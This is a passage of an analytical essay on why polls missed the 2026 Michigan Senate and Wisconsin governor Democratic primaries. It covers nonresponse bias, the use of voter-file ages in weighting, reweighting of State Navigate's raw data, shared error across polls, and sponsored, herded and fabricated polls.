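| Their support for Trump is up to 10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5% | 5.1 |
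| They are the same as respondents | 54.4% | 1.3 |

The last row is ordinary sampling error. It is 1.3 rather than 2.5 because the total margin leaves out the usual multiplication by 1.96, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure pollsters publish.

The third assumption seems mild, but it turns a clear Trump lead into a slight deficit. That shift is the best argument for publishing the total margin. Pollsters know that nonresponse can bias their results, but they quantify only sampling error, and journalists repeat that figure. Dominitz and Manski point to a May 2024 New York Times article that announced Trump leads in five states based on a poll with a response rate of about 1%, and mentioned the rate only near the end.

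The case against the widest bounds is that they discard nearly all the information in a poll. With a response rate of 1.4%, a candidate with 80% support in the sample gets a midpoint estimate of 50.4%, which is almost indistinguishable from a tie. The bounds also ignore how accurate past polls have been. General-election polls with response rates this low usually miss the margin by a few points, which would be very unlikely if the people who refused often differed greatly from the people who answered.

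Shirani-Mehr and colleagues (2018) estimated the total error of polls by comparing past polls with election results. Dominitz and Manski are wary of this approach because it treats the next poll as a random draw from a population of similar polls. The 2020 election supports their objection somewhat, since people's willingness to answer polls can change with politics.

The narrower ranges have a different weakness. Nobody can observe the 10 points in the third row, and two pollsters with identical interviews could print margins of 5 and 20. Past misses are still the best guide to a reasonable range, and in primaries they justify a wide one. (Simulating different degrees of nonresponse is another way to show the same uncertainty.)

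### How pollsters reach people, and what it costs

Low response rates make interviewing expensive. The New York Times/Siena poll took more than 190,000 calls, about 124 for each completed interview, and pollsters have to pay live interviewers for the unsuccessful calls too. In a text-to-web poll, the pollster texts people a link to an online questionnaire, which removes most of the labor. Online panels, whose members have already agreed to take surveys, are also cheap.

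Many pollsters mix these methods. Emerson College Polling's *John James Leads Perry Johnson in GOP Governor Primary* (2026), which also covered Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, combined text messages to voter-file contacts and to a panel of voters with interviews from another online panel.

General-election evidence doesn't show that the expensive methods are clearly better. In 2020, every method overstated support for Democrats by similar amounts. The newsletter Strength In Numbers cites an analysis of 2024 polls by Enns and three colleagues, which compared probability samples, where pollsters select people at random, with samples of volunteers. Probability samples missed the presidential margin by 3.3 points on average and volunteer samples by 4.1. But volunteer samples from pollsters who were open about their methods or shared their data missed by only 2.3. Enns works for Verasight,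 which runs the newsletter's polls, so he has a stake in the result.

These results may not carry over to primaries, where pollsters can't use party and past vote to correct a sample skewed by a cheap method. Primary pollsters also have less money. Many primary polls come from state organizations with small budgets. The political scientist Corwin Smidt of Michigan State University notes that the Detroit Free Press stopped sponsoring a poll in 2026.

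### The 2026 Michigan Democratic Senate primary

Michigan's Democrats had an open Senate seat to defend. Abdul El-Sayed, a former county health director, ran as a progressive, and Haley Stevens, a member of Congress, ran as a moderate. In April, a Glengariff Group poll had Stevens at 25%, El-Sayed at 23% and state senator Mallory McMorrow at 16%, with 36% undecided (Miami Herald, 2026). McMorrow withdrew in early July, too late for her name to be removed from the ballot. By the end of the month, nearly every poll had El-Sayed far ahead.

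| Pollster | Interviews | Respondents | El-Sayed | Stevens | Undecided | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College | July 26–27 | 700 | 54 | 39 | 6 | 15 |
| Tavern Research | July 26–27 | 914 | 46 | 36 | 14 | 10 |
| Public Sentiment Institute | July 25–29 | 762 | 48 | 40 | 13 | 8 |
| Mitchell Research | July 28–29 | 406 | 52 | 38 | 7 | 14 |
| Zenith Research | July 26–30 | 536 | 53 | 34 | 11 | 19 |
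| SoCal Strategies | July 28–30 | 437 | 56 | 39 | 5 | 17 |
| **Result** | August 4 | | 48.45 | 47.55 | | 0.9 |

El-Sayed won by less than a point, one of the narrowest margins in any Senate primary in the state's history, according to Smart Politics (2026). The six polls missed the margin by 13 points on average. That is no worse than usual for a Senate or governor primary, but all six missed in the same direction.

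Excluding undecided voters, Emerson had El-Sayed at 58%, and he got 50.5%. If nonresponse were the only cause of the miss, about four of his supporters would have had to reply for every three of Stevens's, the same ratio as in the tied race at the start of this discussion. Dominitz and Manski's approach, allowing for a difference of 10 points in either direction between people who answered and people who didn't, would have given readers a total margin of about 10 points, enough to cover the result.

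Governor Gretchen Whitmer endorsed Stevens at the end of July, and Senator Gary Peters and former senator Debbie Stabenow also backed her late in the race. Steve Mitchell, of Mitchell Research, told the Washington Examiner that the whole party establishment had come out for Stevens in the last week to 10 days. Outside groups also spent $62 million on advertising for her, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though much of it ran before the final polls.

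But Michiganders had already cast 832,435 ballots by July 29, according to the Michigan Department of State's *One week before the Primary Election* (2026). That was about a third of the final total of 2.57 million for both parties. If Democrats returned their ballots at the same rate as Republicans, the lead among the remaining voters would have had to fall by 19 points in a week to account for the whole miss.

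Undecided voters alone couldn't have closed the gap. The six polls averaged 51.5% for El-Sayed, 37.7% for Stevens and 9.3% undecided. If every undecided voter had chosen Stevens, El-Sayed would still have won by 4 or 5 points. When Emerson asked its undecided voters which way they leaned, slightly more leaned toward El-Sayed. Late movement probably explains part of the miss, but it could explain all of it only if many El-Sayed supporters had switched.

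**The wrong electorate.** MIRS (2026), a Michigan political news service, counted about 1.49 million votes in the Democratic primary for governor, held the same day. That was 42% more votes than in 2002, the previous high as a share of registered voters, and the share itself rose by about a third. Total turnout, though, was only 2% above the 2020 record, according to *Northern Michigan Counties Lead The Way To Biggest August Primary In State History* (Manning, 2026). The surge was therefore mostly a shift between the parties. Michigan voters can choose either party's ballot, and the Republicans had no contest for the Senate. A Republican commentator told MIRS that some Republicans had probably crossed over, but not many.

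Mitchell argued that small errors in the age mix could have produced large errors in the polls. In Emerson's poll, El-Sayed led by 42 points among voters under 50 and by 12 among those in their 50s, while Stevens led by 14 among those over 60. El-Sayed's overall lead of 15 points implies that over-60s were only about 40% of the sample. The median voter in the 2024 primaries nationwide was 65. If over-60s were 55% of Michigan's voters and under-50s were 28%, the same interviews would have given El-Sayed a lead of about 6 points. The true mix may have been younger, given the surge, but the age mix could plausibly account for several points of Emerson's miss.

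Smidt thinks that the pollsters modeled the wrong electorate because their voter files were poor. In WKAR's *Why polls got the Michigan Democratic Senate primary so wrong*, he says that Michigan has 1,500 local clerks and little public information on who votes in which party's August primary, so national vendors guess. One file lists his wife, who votes Democratic, as a Republican, and his mother, who has voted from the same address for 40 years, is missing. Michigan voters don't register by party, so the "party registration" that Emerson weighted on was presumably a vendor's estimate.

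Carlson's poll had the largest miss in the table, at 18 points. He told the Washington Examiner that he had reweighted it to the most Stevens-friendly electorate he could justify, and El-Sayed still led by double digits. Errors in the assumed electorate can therefore explain at most about half of the miss, and the rest must come from nonresponse or late changes of mind.

Carlson blames nonresponse. His sample had enough rural white voters without degrees who pay little attention to politics, but those who took his survey were much more favorable to El-Sayed than those who voted. He describes "a group of people out there who don't take polls but do vote". He doesn't know why they don't answer, but they may be less enthusiastic, distrust institutions, or have the wrong telephone number in the file. Weighting on age, race, region or education would not correct for their absence.

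His account fits the formula well, but it's hard to test because anyone whose poll misses by 18 points can say that the right people didn't answer.

Two weeks after the Michigan primary, Desjardins and Anderson interviewed Courtney Kennedy of the polling company Ipsos for the PBS NewsHour segment *Why primary polls appear to be so inaccurate this year*. Kennedy said that text-to-web polls dominated in Michigan because they were cheap, and that they reached engaged, younger and more progressive voters much better than moderates. She said one poll with more rigorous telephone interviewing did significantly better at finding Stevens's supporters.

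Kennedy didn't name that poll. It may have been Glengariff's from July 8 to 11, which had Stevens ahead by 48% to 41%. That missed by 8 points in the other direction, which is better than most of the late polls but still inaccurate. A poll from July 10 to 14 by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, had El-Sayed ahead by 54% to 41%. The two leads are 20 points apart, far more than sampling error would explain. Late movement can't explain the gap either, because both polls were taken in the same week, more than two weeks before Whitmer's endorsement. The people who answered, or the way the pollsters weighted them, must have differed a lot.

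Carlson at first suspected that his use of text messages had caused his poll's miss, but he dropped the idea when Marquette, which used live callers, also missed badly in Wisconsin. The comparison isn't a fair test of text messaging, because Marquette's miss came mainly from undecided voters.

Polls from El-Sayed's own side probably raised his lead in the averages a little, because campaigns publish the polls they like. The Democratic strategist Simon Rosenberg counted 8 of 18 polls over two months as coming from El-Sayed's campaign or its allies, according to Wheeler's *Everyone Is Mad At Pollsters Again After Botch In Michigan*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire. These polls can't be the main cause of the miss, because Emerson and Mitchell had El-Sayed ahead by 15 and 14 points.

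The polls most likely missed because several errors pointed the same way. The late polls included too many people who were eager to talk about El-Sayed, probably in part because pollsters used cheap methods to reach them, and some polls also assumed too young an electorate. Then the endorsements moved some voters to Stevens. Nobody has published the data needed to say how much each contributed. My best guess is that nonresponse contributed most, but that depends heavily on Carlson's reweighting and on the gap between the two polls in July.

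It doesn't follow that polls always flatter progressives, since a week later they understated Peggy Flanagan in Minnesota by even more.

The day before the general election, York (2026) predicted in *Michigan race ends with acrimony and funky polls — again* that El-Sayed would end up as either a senator or a case study in partisan nonresponse bias. Polling averages had him about 5 points ahead of the Republican, Mike Rogers, and he won by 7. But a sample with too many progressives and too few moderates distorts a poll much less in November, when most of both groups vote for the Democrat. The small polling error in November is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong in August.

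## What went wrong in Wisconsin's 2026 governor primary

Wisconsin's Democrats chose their candidate for governor on August 11, 2026, a week after the Michigan primary, and the polls missed by even more than they had in Michigan. David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, beat Francesca Hong, a state representative and democratic socialist, by 39.8% to 39.3%. Polls in the weeks before had put Hong ahead by 18 to 36 points (Clement 2026, *Wisconsin surprise raises big questions about polls and Dem voters*). The miss is unusually well documented because State Navigate interviewed several hundred voters twice, then let Morris publish whatever he found in its raw data.

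### A month of withdrawals

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Crowley withdraws and endorses Sara Rodriguez, the lieutenant governor |
| July 17 | Rodriguez withdraws |
| July 18 | Crowley returns, with the endorsement of Governor Tony Evers |
| July 22–27 | Marquette's last poll |
| July 23–26 | State Navigate's first poll |
| July 30 | Mandela Barnes, second in the polls, withdraws |
| August 3–6 | State Navigate's second poll |
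| August 11 | Primary |

Crowley was out of the race for only ten days. Soon after he endorsed Rodriguez, her campaign collapsed in a campaign finance scandal, as Kilmer (2026) reported in *Crowley Reenters Governor's Race With Evers' Endorsement*. Evers, who was retiring, then backed Crowley.

Candidates who withdrew stayed on the ballot. About 38% of Democratic voters cast their ballots early, and 39% of those did so before Barnes withdrew and the field was final, according to Marquette Law School's *And How Many Early Voters Wasted Their Vote* (2026). Those early voters couldn't vote again, because the state elections commission had ruled in July against replacing absentee ballots (FOX6's *Wisconsin primary election results, Tuesday takeaways*). Barnes, Rodriguez and Missy Hughes, who had all withdrawn, together took 8.6% of the vote, or about 68,000 votes, and Crowley won by about 3,800.

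The last week went badly for Hong. She struggled to explain to CNN why she had once posted "cancel Thanksgiving", and she had no television advertising to answer the attacks, according to Axios' *Pollsters missed again in Wisconsin. Here's why*. Crowley spent the same week touring the state with Evers.

### The final polls

| | Marquette, July 22–27 | State Navigate, July 23–26 | State Navigate, August 3–6 | Result |
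|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong | 38 | 44 | 44 | 39.3 |
| Crowley | 7 | 15 | 24 | 39.8 |
| Barnes, Rodriguez, Hughes | 16 | 19 | 6 | 8.6 |
| Kelda Roys, Joel Brennan | 4 | 8 | 16 | about 12 |
| Undecided | 34 | 13 | 10 | |
| Hong's lead over Crowley | 31 | 29 | 20 | −0.5 |

The August figures come from UpNorthNews' *New WI governor poll* (2026) and count the next choice of people whose candidate had withdrawn. Morris also quotes the poll as 44 to 22 and 44 to 20, so the miss he set out to explain is anywhere from 20 to 24 points.

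Marquette's poll contained several signs that the race could still move. *Marquette Law Poll finds expanded support for Hong in Democratic primary* (Marquette Law School, 2026) reports that 67% of Democratic primary voters hadn't heard enough about Crowley to have an opinion of him. Evers's endorsement made 36% more likely to support Crowley, but only 13% of that group had picked him, fewer than had picked Barnes or Hong, and 46% were undecided. Among voters aged 60 and over, 46% were also undecided and only 14% supported Hong.

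Marquette's conclusion that late deciders went almost entirely to Crowley is consistent with the vote totals. Half of the voters in Marquette's poll were undecided or backed Barnes. Subtracting the votes for withdrawn candidates leaves about 42 points for the four candidates still running. Crowley needed 33 of those points to reach his final share, Roys and Brennan together took about 8, and Hong took 1.

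But Hong gained oddly little, going from 38% in the Marquette Law School Poll to 39% in the primary. When Marquette pressed its undecided voters, 22% leaned to her and 11% to Crowley. Marquette argues that the two shares are so close that her supporters can't have been overrepresented in the poll. That doesn't follow, because when a third of voters are undecided, a candidate's share in the poll should be lower than her final share unless nearly all of those undecided voters reject her. Hong either lost about as many supporters as she gained in those two weeks, or had less support than the poll showed to begin with.

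### State Navigate changes its weights

After State Navigate's July poll, its director, Chaz Nuttycombe, wrote that Hong was "almost certainly going to win." Fewer than 1% of people under 30 usually answer State Navigate's surveys, but this time they replied at about the same rate as everyone else, and Hong led among them by 64 points. Nuttycombe took the higher response rate as a likely sign of record youth turnout. It could equally have meant that Hong's young supporters were unusually keen to take a poll about her, which can create a false lead.

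Then the Michigan polls missed while State Navigate was conducting its second round of interviews. Nuttycombe responded by assuming an older electorate. He cut the target for voters under 30 from 18% to 9% and raised the target for those 65 and over from 34% to 44%. He also warned readers that no weighting could rule out that Hong's voters were more eager to answer polls.

State Navigate tested how much the result depended on these choices. Hong still led 41% to 24% in an electorate with 7% of voters under 30, 51% aged 65 or over and a larger Black share. She led 35% to 20% even when people a vendor had classed as moderate or conservative made up 90% of the electorate.

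Voting history mattered more. Hong led Crowley by 50 points among people who had voted in none of the last four primaries, by 32 among those who had voted in one or two, by 15 among those who had voted in three, and by 8 among those who had voted in all four. A poll that counted only people who had voted in all four would still have had her 8 points ahead. The wrong mix of habitual and occasional voters can therefore explain at most roughly 12 points of the 20-point miss. The real figure is probably well below that, since turnout was 24% higher than in the 2024 Democratic Senate primary and many of these voters can't have been regulars.

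### Reweighting the raw data

Morris wrote the weighting program that State Navigate uses, and the group's August document lists him on its polling committee, so he knew the data well but was not an outsider. He first recreated the published result from the raw files, which ruled out a processing mistake. He also found that the August weights had hardly changed anything, because the sample already resembled the targets.

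He then replaced the targets using two versions of the primary electorate, both drawn from the file of L2, a company that sells voter data. One version included Democrats and nonpartisans who had voted in at least 11% of the even-year primaries open to them. The other included active voters listed as having voted in a Democratic primary since 2016. In both, people 65 and over made up 52% to 53% of voters whose age L2 knew, and people under 30 made up 2% to 3%.

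According to Morris, weighting the August interviews to these electorates by party, age, race, sex and education cut the error on the margin from 24 points to about 14, though his newsletter has also put the remaining error at about 10. Morris thought the sample still had too many people on the left. About 38% of it was "very liberal", compared with 25% in an exit poll of Wisconsin's 2016 primary voters. When he added ideology and income as weighting targets, Hong's lead fell to 2.4 points and the error to about 3.

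The two L2 electorates agree closely, which somewhat reassured Morris, but the reassurance is weak because both come from the same company's file and share its gaps. Wisconsin has no party registration and doesn't record which party's primary a person votes in, so L2 must have estimated each voter's party and choice of primary.

The ideology target is even weaker. It comes from a survey taken ten years earlier, in a contest between Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and Morris chose it after he knew the result. His more useful finding is that the choice of an ideology target moved the poll's lead by about 11 points. A pollster could have discovered that before the vote without knowing the right target, and published a range of estimates.

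### The people interviewed twice

Some of the error came from people who changed their minds after State Navigate had finished polling. Hong's lead fell from 33.6 points to 27.1 among the 633 people whom Morris could match between the two polls, though State Navigate counts only 539 such people. Morris's July file also has 1,284 respondents, while the published poll has 1,085, so he probably kept interviews that State Navigate had removed.

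The lead was falling by about two-thirds of a point a day. At that pace, Hong would have lost another 3 points in the five days between the last interviews and the vote. Morris estimates that the late movement was larger, at 6 to 10 points, because he thinks the shift sped up over the final weekend. That is plausible given the news that week, but nobody interviewed the same people again after August 6.

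According to UpNorthNews, 39% of Barnes's supporters moved to Crowley, 28% to Hong and 20% to Roys, while 12% were undecided. Morris gives lower figures for all three candidates, 25%, 19% and 14%, perhaps because he included people who had already voted for Barnes.

Among the 40 respondents who had been undecided in July and had since chosen a candidate, 40% backed Crowley and 20% backed Hong. The margin of error on that 20-point lead was 23 points, so late deciders as a whole might have split evenly. Morris applied the 40–20 split to the remaining undecided voters, which took 2 points off Hong's lead under his final weights and produced a tie at 34%. The margin was almost exactly right, but the estimates for both leaders were still 5 points too low. The estimates for Roys and Brennan were 7 and 5 points too high, so many of their supporters must have moved to a front-runner at the end.

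Nuttycombe told Axios that his poll's web page had more than 10,000 visits from Wisconsin and the surrounding area, and that Hong's opponents probably used the poll to decide which of her rivals to support. If he is right, publishing the poll made it less accurate.

### A stress test for nonresponse

To estimate how much of the error came from people who don't answer polls, Morris used the measure of unadjusted bias for proportions, which Rebecca Andridge, Brady West, Rod Little and co-authors published in 2019. In four steps, the method estimates how wrong a poll would be under different assumptions about why people answered.

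1. Fit a statistical model that combines everything known about each respondent, such as age, education, party and ideology, into one score that predicts the vote. Morris's score had a correlation of about 0.6 with whether people chose Hong or Crowley.
2. Calculate the average score in the electorate that the pollster expects, and compare it with the average among respondents. In the August sample, 49.2% of people who had decided backed Hong. Morris's final target electorate, the one with ideology and income, implied 38.8%.
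3. Choose a number, φ, for how far the decision to answer depended on the vote itself. At φ = 0, it depended only on traits that the score captures, so ordinary weighting can fix the problem. At φ = 1, it depended only on the vote.
4. Move φ from 0 to 1 and record the estimate at each value.

The method works by enlarging the gap from step 2. For a survey average, the estimated bias is the gap in average scores, measured in standard deviations, multiplied by

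(φ + (1 − φ) × *r*) / (φ × *r* + (1 − φ))

where *r* is the correlation between the score and the answer. For percentages, the method uses the same multiplier on a transformed scale. With *r* = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.6 at φ = 0, 1 at φ = 0.5 and 1.67 at φ = 1, so the most pessimistic assumption gives nearly three times the correction of the most optimistic one. With *r* = 0.9 it would run only from 0.9 to 1.11. The better a pollster can predict votes from known traits, the less room there is for hidden nonresponse.

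With the final targets, Hong's estimated share matched her result at a φ close to 0, as it would if ordinary weighting could have corrected the whole error. Crowley's estimate required a φ of about 0.5 to match, the value that Andridge and colleagues suggest as a reasonable guess. When Morris controlled only for demographics, he needed a φ of about 0.7 to reproduce Hong's share.

The test would have found no bias if State Navigate had run it before publishing, with the electorate it expected. With State Navigate's own targets, Hong's estimate stayed at about 49% whatever φ was. The sample already resembled those targets, so the gap in scores was close to zero, and multiplying it by 1.67 made almost no difference. Late changes of mind also make a poll differ from the result, so a φ of 0.7 covers both those changes and nonresponse.

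Morris compared the share of Hong's and Crowley's July supporters who took the second survey, and it was 51.2% for both. This shows only that the two groups were equally willing to take a second poll after answering a first.

Morris also weighted the August sample to match the actual result. Seniors rose only from 43% to 46% of the sample, and very liberal people fell from 41% to 36%. He concluded that the poll had mismeasured support within demographic groups, not the sizes of the groups. The check can't support that conclusion, because a small change in the age mix is what one would see under either explanation. In a hypothetical sample, 40% are seniors, of whom 20% back Hong, and 60% are younger people, of whom 60% do. Hong has 44%. If seniors are really 55% of voters, she gets 38%, and the age mix accounts for the whole error. But weighting this sample to give Hong 38% raises the share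 of seniors only to 42%, because age predicts the vote imperfectly.

### Three versions of the breakdown

Morris has divided the error in State Navigate's August poll three times.

| Source of error, in points on the margin | First version | Revised version | Reply to Marquette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets | 10 | 5–10 | 10 |
| Late movement | 6 | 6–10 | 5–10 |
| Nonresponse within groups | 2 | 2–5 | 5 |
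| Total | 18 | 13–25 | 20–25 |

The first version left 6 points of the 24-point error unexplained. Morris replaced the single figures with ranges in *I reanalyzed the raw data from Wisconsin's primary polls*. The range for wrong targets probably reflects a test in which he varied how many voters of unknown age he assumed were under 30. With weights for demographics and party but not ideology, Hong's lead ranged from 13.8 to 19.7 points, 4 to 10 points below the lead in the unweighted sample.

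The distinction between wrong targets and nonresponse is partly a matter of definition. A sample with too many very liberal people has a nonresponse problem, but it becomes a weighting problem once someone supplies a target for ideology. Morris says a reasonable ideology target would remove most of both errors.

### The missing ages

The Marquette poll's researchers objected to the 2% to 3% figure for voters under 30. Wisconsin collects birth dates when people register but doesn't sell them, so L2 has to get voters' ages from commercial data, which covers fewer young people. John Johnson of Marquette compared L2's counts with official state counts and found that L2's file had ages for 3% of registered voters under 25, 22% of those aged 25 to 34, and 94% of those 65 and over (Marquette Law School, 2026). In the census tract covering the University of Wisconsin's Madison campus, 99.4% of the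 records had no birth date.

Leaving out people of unknown age therefore makes any electorate look old. People under 35 are 22.5% of Wisconsin's registered voters but only 5% of those whose age L2 knows. Johnson also checked the file against a Census Bureau survey that asks people after each November election whether they voted. In 2024, people under 30 were 14% of voters in the survey but 3% of voters with a known age in the file.

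State Navigate had noticed the same gap before the primary. Its voter file gives many people an impossible birth year of 1800, and about half of the people in this group who answered its polls were under 30. Johnson's tables imply a somewhat lower share. Subtracting L2's counts from the official ones leaves about 1.2 million registered voters without a usable age. Of these, 25% are under 25 and 31% are between 25 and 34, so roughly 40% are under 30. The share is probably lower among those who vote in primaries.

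In *What percent of Wisconsin likely Democratic primary voters are ages 18-30?*, Morris (2026) replied that Johnson's 14% for Wisconsin described November voters, who are younger than primary voters. To estimate the difference, he used Minnesota, where L2 has good data on age. People aged 18 to 30 were 14% of Minnesota's voters in 2024 but 11% of its likely Democratic primary voters. Morris subtracted those 3 points from Johnson's figure, then 2 more because Minnesota's voters are younger than Wisconsin's, and arrived at 9%.

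The last subtraction looks like a mistake. The 14% was already a Wisconsin figure, so it needed no adjustment for the difference between the states, and without that step the answer is 11%. Subtracting 2 points from Minnesota's 11% does give 9%. Both results are close to the roughly 10% guessed by one of his readers, a former Oregon secretary of state who had found 6% to 8% in four other states' primaries.

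State Navigate's August target for voters under 30 was 9%. If that is right, the August poll did not have too many people under 30, and they can't be why it missed. Morris's own test supports this. Under his final weights, raising the under-30 share to 8% added only 2.5 points to Hong's lead. Most of the 10 points that he attributes to the targets must come from something else, which he now calls "other weirdness" in State Navigate's weights. One possible cause is the share of voters over 65. Another is party, which State Navigate weighted on in July but not in August, and which Morris put back.

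The argument over age matters less to Marquette's result than its objection suggests. According to Morris, 18% of Marquette's sample was under 30. Hong led Crowley by 62 points in that group and by 5 among people aged 60 and over. By the wrong-electorate formula, moving 9% of the sample from the youngest group to the oldest would have cut her lead by about 5 points, and the poll missed by more than 31.

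Wisconsin's voting records can't settle the age question on their own, and Morris concludes that "We will never know for sure." The file that the state sells shows who voted in August, but not their ages or which party's ballot they chose, and the Census Bureau's survey covers only November elections. The elections commission has birth dates and publishes monthly counts of registered voters by age. It could in principle publish the same counts for August voters, but they would combine both parties' voters.

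### How much of Crowley's gain came late

Everyone involved accepts that Crowley gained a lot after late July. Johnson thinks it at least as likely as not that most of his gains came in the last two weeks. Even State Navigate's July poll, which had Crowley at twice Marquette's figure, was 25 points below his final 40%. Morris agrees that voters moved but thinks movement alone can't explain 31 points. Nuttycombe's explanation is that "One candidate's voters wanted to answer polls." He also suggested to Axios that some regular Republican voters had crossed over to stop Hong, which the open primary allowed. There is no count of these voters, but if they were 5% of the electorate, backed Crowley over Hong by 80% to 5% and were missing from a poll with Hong 20 points ahead, they would account for about 5 points of its miss.

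Early ballots can help test these explanations, because late events can't change a vote already cast. In State Navigate's August poll, 22% of likely voters had already voted, and they had chosen Hong over Crowley by 48% to 14%. Milwaukee counts most of its early ballots separately, and Marquette Law School calculated that Crowley won them by 38.7% to 34.3%.

Early voters eventually made up 38% of the electorate, so nearly 60% of them had voted by the time of the poll. If the poll was right about those voters, and Milwaukee's early voters were typical of the state's, Crowley must have won the remaining early voters by about 57 points. But he won Milwaukee's election-day vote by less than 2. Milwaukee is Crowley's home, and the poll had Hong's lead about 9 points smaller in Milwaukee County than statewide, but adjusting for that still leaves a gap of more than 40 points between the two margins.

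State Navigate's sample therefore probably overstated Hong's support by a wide margin even among people who had already voted and couldn't switch. This counts against late movement as the main cause of its miss, and suggests that Morris's 5 points for nonresponse may be too low. The comparison can't show whether the poll's early voters had the wrong mix of ages or were unrepresentative in some other way. It also rests on one city and about 320 respondents, who may have misremembered or misreported their votes. Other large Wisconsin municipalities also count early ballots centrally, so the same comparison should be possible there.

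## From several polls to a probability of winning

Forecasters usually average several polls of a race. In the six late polls of Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Abdul El-Sayed led by 8 to 19 points, with an average lead of about 14 and a standard deviation of 4.2. If the polls' errors had been unrelated, the average would typically have been off by 4.2 divided by √6, or 1.7 points, but it was off by 13.

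### Shared error

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from poll to poll. Suppose all polls of a race share an error on the lead with a typical size (root mean square) of *b* points, and each poll also has its own error with a typical size of *s*. The average of *k* polls then has a typical error of

√( *b*² + *s*² / *k* )

The squares add because the two errors are independent. Averaging *k* separate errors divides their variance by *k*, but it leaves *b*² as it was. With *b* = 10 and *s* = 8, the formula gives these typical errors:

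| Polls in the average | With a shared error of 10 | If none of the error were shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 2.9 |

Five polls are worth about one and a half independent ones, and no number of polls is worth more than 1.64.

These values of *b* and *s* are realistic for a presidential primary. A typical error of 12.8 points for one poll corresponds to an average error of 10.2 points, close to the 10.0-point average error of polls in the 2020 primaries. The shared error is probably larger in Senate and governor primaries. The 13-point average miss in those races seems to be for averages of polls, which would mean that a typical error of about 16 points remained after averaging.

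Close agreement between polls is not evidence that their shared error is small, because their scatter reflects only *s*. Francesca Hong lost the Wisconsin primary although the two most recent public polls before it had her ahead of David Crowley by 22 and 25 points, according to Talking Points Memo's *‘Prediction’ Markets Get Trounced in Hong’s Defeat* (2026). Even the latest poll from Crowley's camp had her 19 points ahead.

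The best measurement of shared error comes from general elections. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, covers 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical error on the Republican's share of the two-party vote was about 3.5 points, or 7 points on the margin. That is about twice what most published margins of error imply. The 95% ranges calculated by assuming simple random sampling contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of governor polls and 88% of presidential polls.

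Shirani-Mehr and colleagues split the error in each race into a bias common to all its polls and the scatter around it. The shared bias averaged 2.1 points of vote share in Senate races, 2.3 in governor races and 1.2 in presidential races. In Senate races, it accounted for roughly half of the total variance. They suggest that polls share a bias because pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people, use similar likely-voter models and correct for nonresponse in similar ways. The bias showed no clear trend over the period, although response rates fell from 36% to 9%.

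Their model lets the polls' error change only in a straight line over the last three weeks. Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, replaced the straight line with a random walk, in which support takes a small random step each day until the election reveals its true value. This lets the model treat a poll from two months out as an accurate reading of opinion that later moved. They found that earlier estimates of bias were too extreme by 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races, and that estimates of the extra scatter were two to three times too large. They also showed that under the older method, the candidate whom polls seemed to favor could depend on how many days of polling were included.

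Late movement reduces a forecast's accuracy as much as polling bias does, so this correction doesn't make the forecast more certain. It does help forecasters decide how much weight to give an old poll, because polls go out of date quickly when opinion moves quickly, as it does in primaries.

*Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2026) describes *The Economist*'s model for presidential elections. The model treats each poll's result as the sum of public opinion that day, a polling error shared across the state, and separate effects for the pollster, the interviewing method and the population sampled. The state errors are correlated, so a miss in one state makes a miss in similar states more likely. But the model starts by assuming that the shared error is zero on average, and polls from the current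 campaign can't reveal its size, so a forecaster has to estimate that from past elections.

### Sponsored, copied and fake polls

Campaigns add another error when they publish only the polls that help them. Suppose a campaign commissions three honest polls, each with an independent error of 8 points, and releases the best. The published poll will overstate the candidate's lead by about 7 points on average, on top of any shared error. With five polls, the overstatement is about 9 points. If 8 of the 18 polls in an average come from one side, as a strategist counted in Michigan, and each overstates the lead by 7 points, the average shifts toward that side by about 3 points.

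Maine's governor, Janet Mills, left the state's Democratic Senate primary in April 2026 after trailing by an average of 33 points in a month of polling. Most of those polls came from sources tied to her opponent's campaign, according to Washington Monthly (2026). She was probably still behind, but perhaps by much less. In Hawaii, state senator Jarrett Keohokalole published an internal poll that showed him leading a House primary, which he lost by 21 points. However, Washington Monthly credits Public Policy Polling, which works for campaigns, with several accurate primary surveys in 2026. The 2024 version of *The Economist*'s model corrects for sponsorship by estimating how far party-sponsored polls lean and subtracting that amount.

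Pollsters can also copy one another, a practice called herding, which Silver Bulletin suspected in 2024. If each pollster reports a lead halfway between its latest interviews and the existing average, the scatter falls by about half. The average then looks twice as precise, but the error the polls share stays the same. One pollster went further in 2026, admitting that in a survey of Florida's primary for governor it had moved some respondents from the candidate they chose to another because the results "did not align with our read of the race", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026).

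Copying would make polls agree more closely than chance can explain, but the six Michigan polls did not. Sampling error alone should have given their leads a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, or about 5.3 if weighting reduced their precision as much as it reduced Marquette's. The actual standard deviation was 4.2. Six polls are too few to rule out copying, but the miss can be explained without it.

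In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published polls of the Wisconsin primary, the Nevada governor's race and the Los Angeles mayor's race without interviewing anyone. The 21-year-old man behind the firm called the polls a "short-term social experiment" (Michigan Public, *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, 2026). The Los Angeles mayor, Karen Bass, had already promoted the poll that showed her ahead. AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication as a serious breach of ethics.

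The main independent trackers caught the fake polls by asking ordinary questions. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne asked where the firm got its voter file and who did part of the fieldwork, and got no reply. *The New York Times* and Real Clear Politics also left the polls out. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) quotes Radcliffe as admitting that a better-prepared hoaxer could have given plausible answers.

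The fake poll had Hong 23 points ahead, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). That was close to what real pollsters were finding, so comparing it with other polls would not have exposed it, and it would have done little harm to a forecast. Adding a 23-point lead to five polls with an average lead of 20 raises the average by half a point. A fake does most harm in a race with few polls, where it may be one of two.

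### Turning a lead into odds

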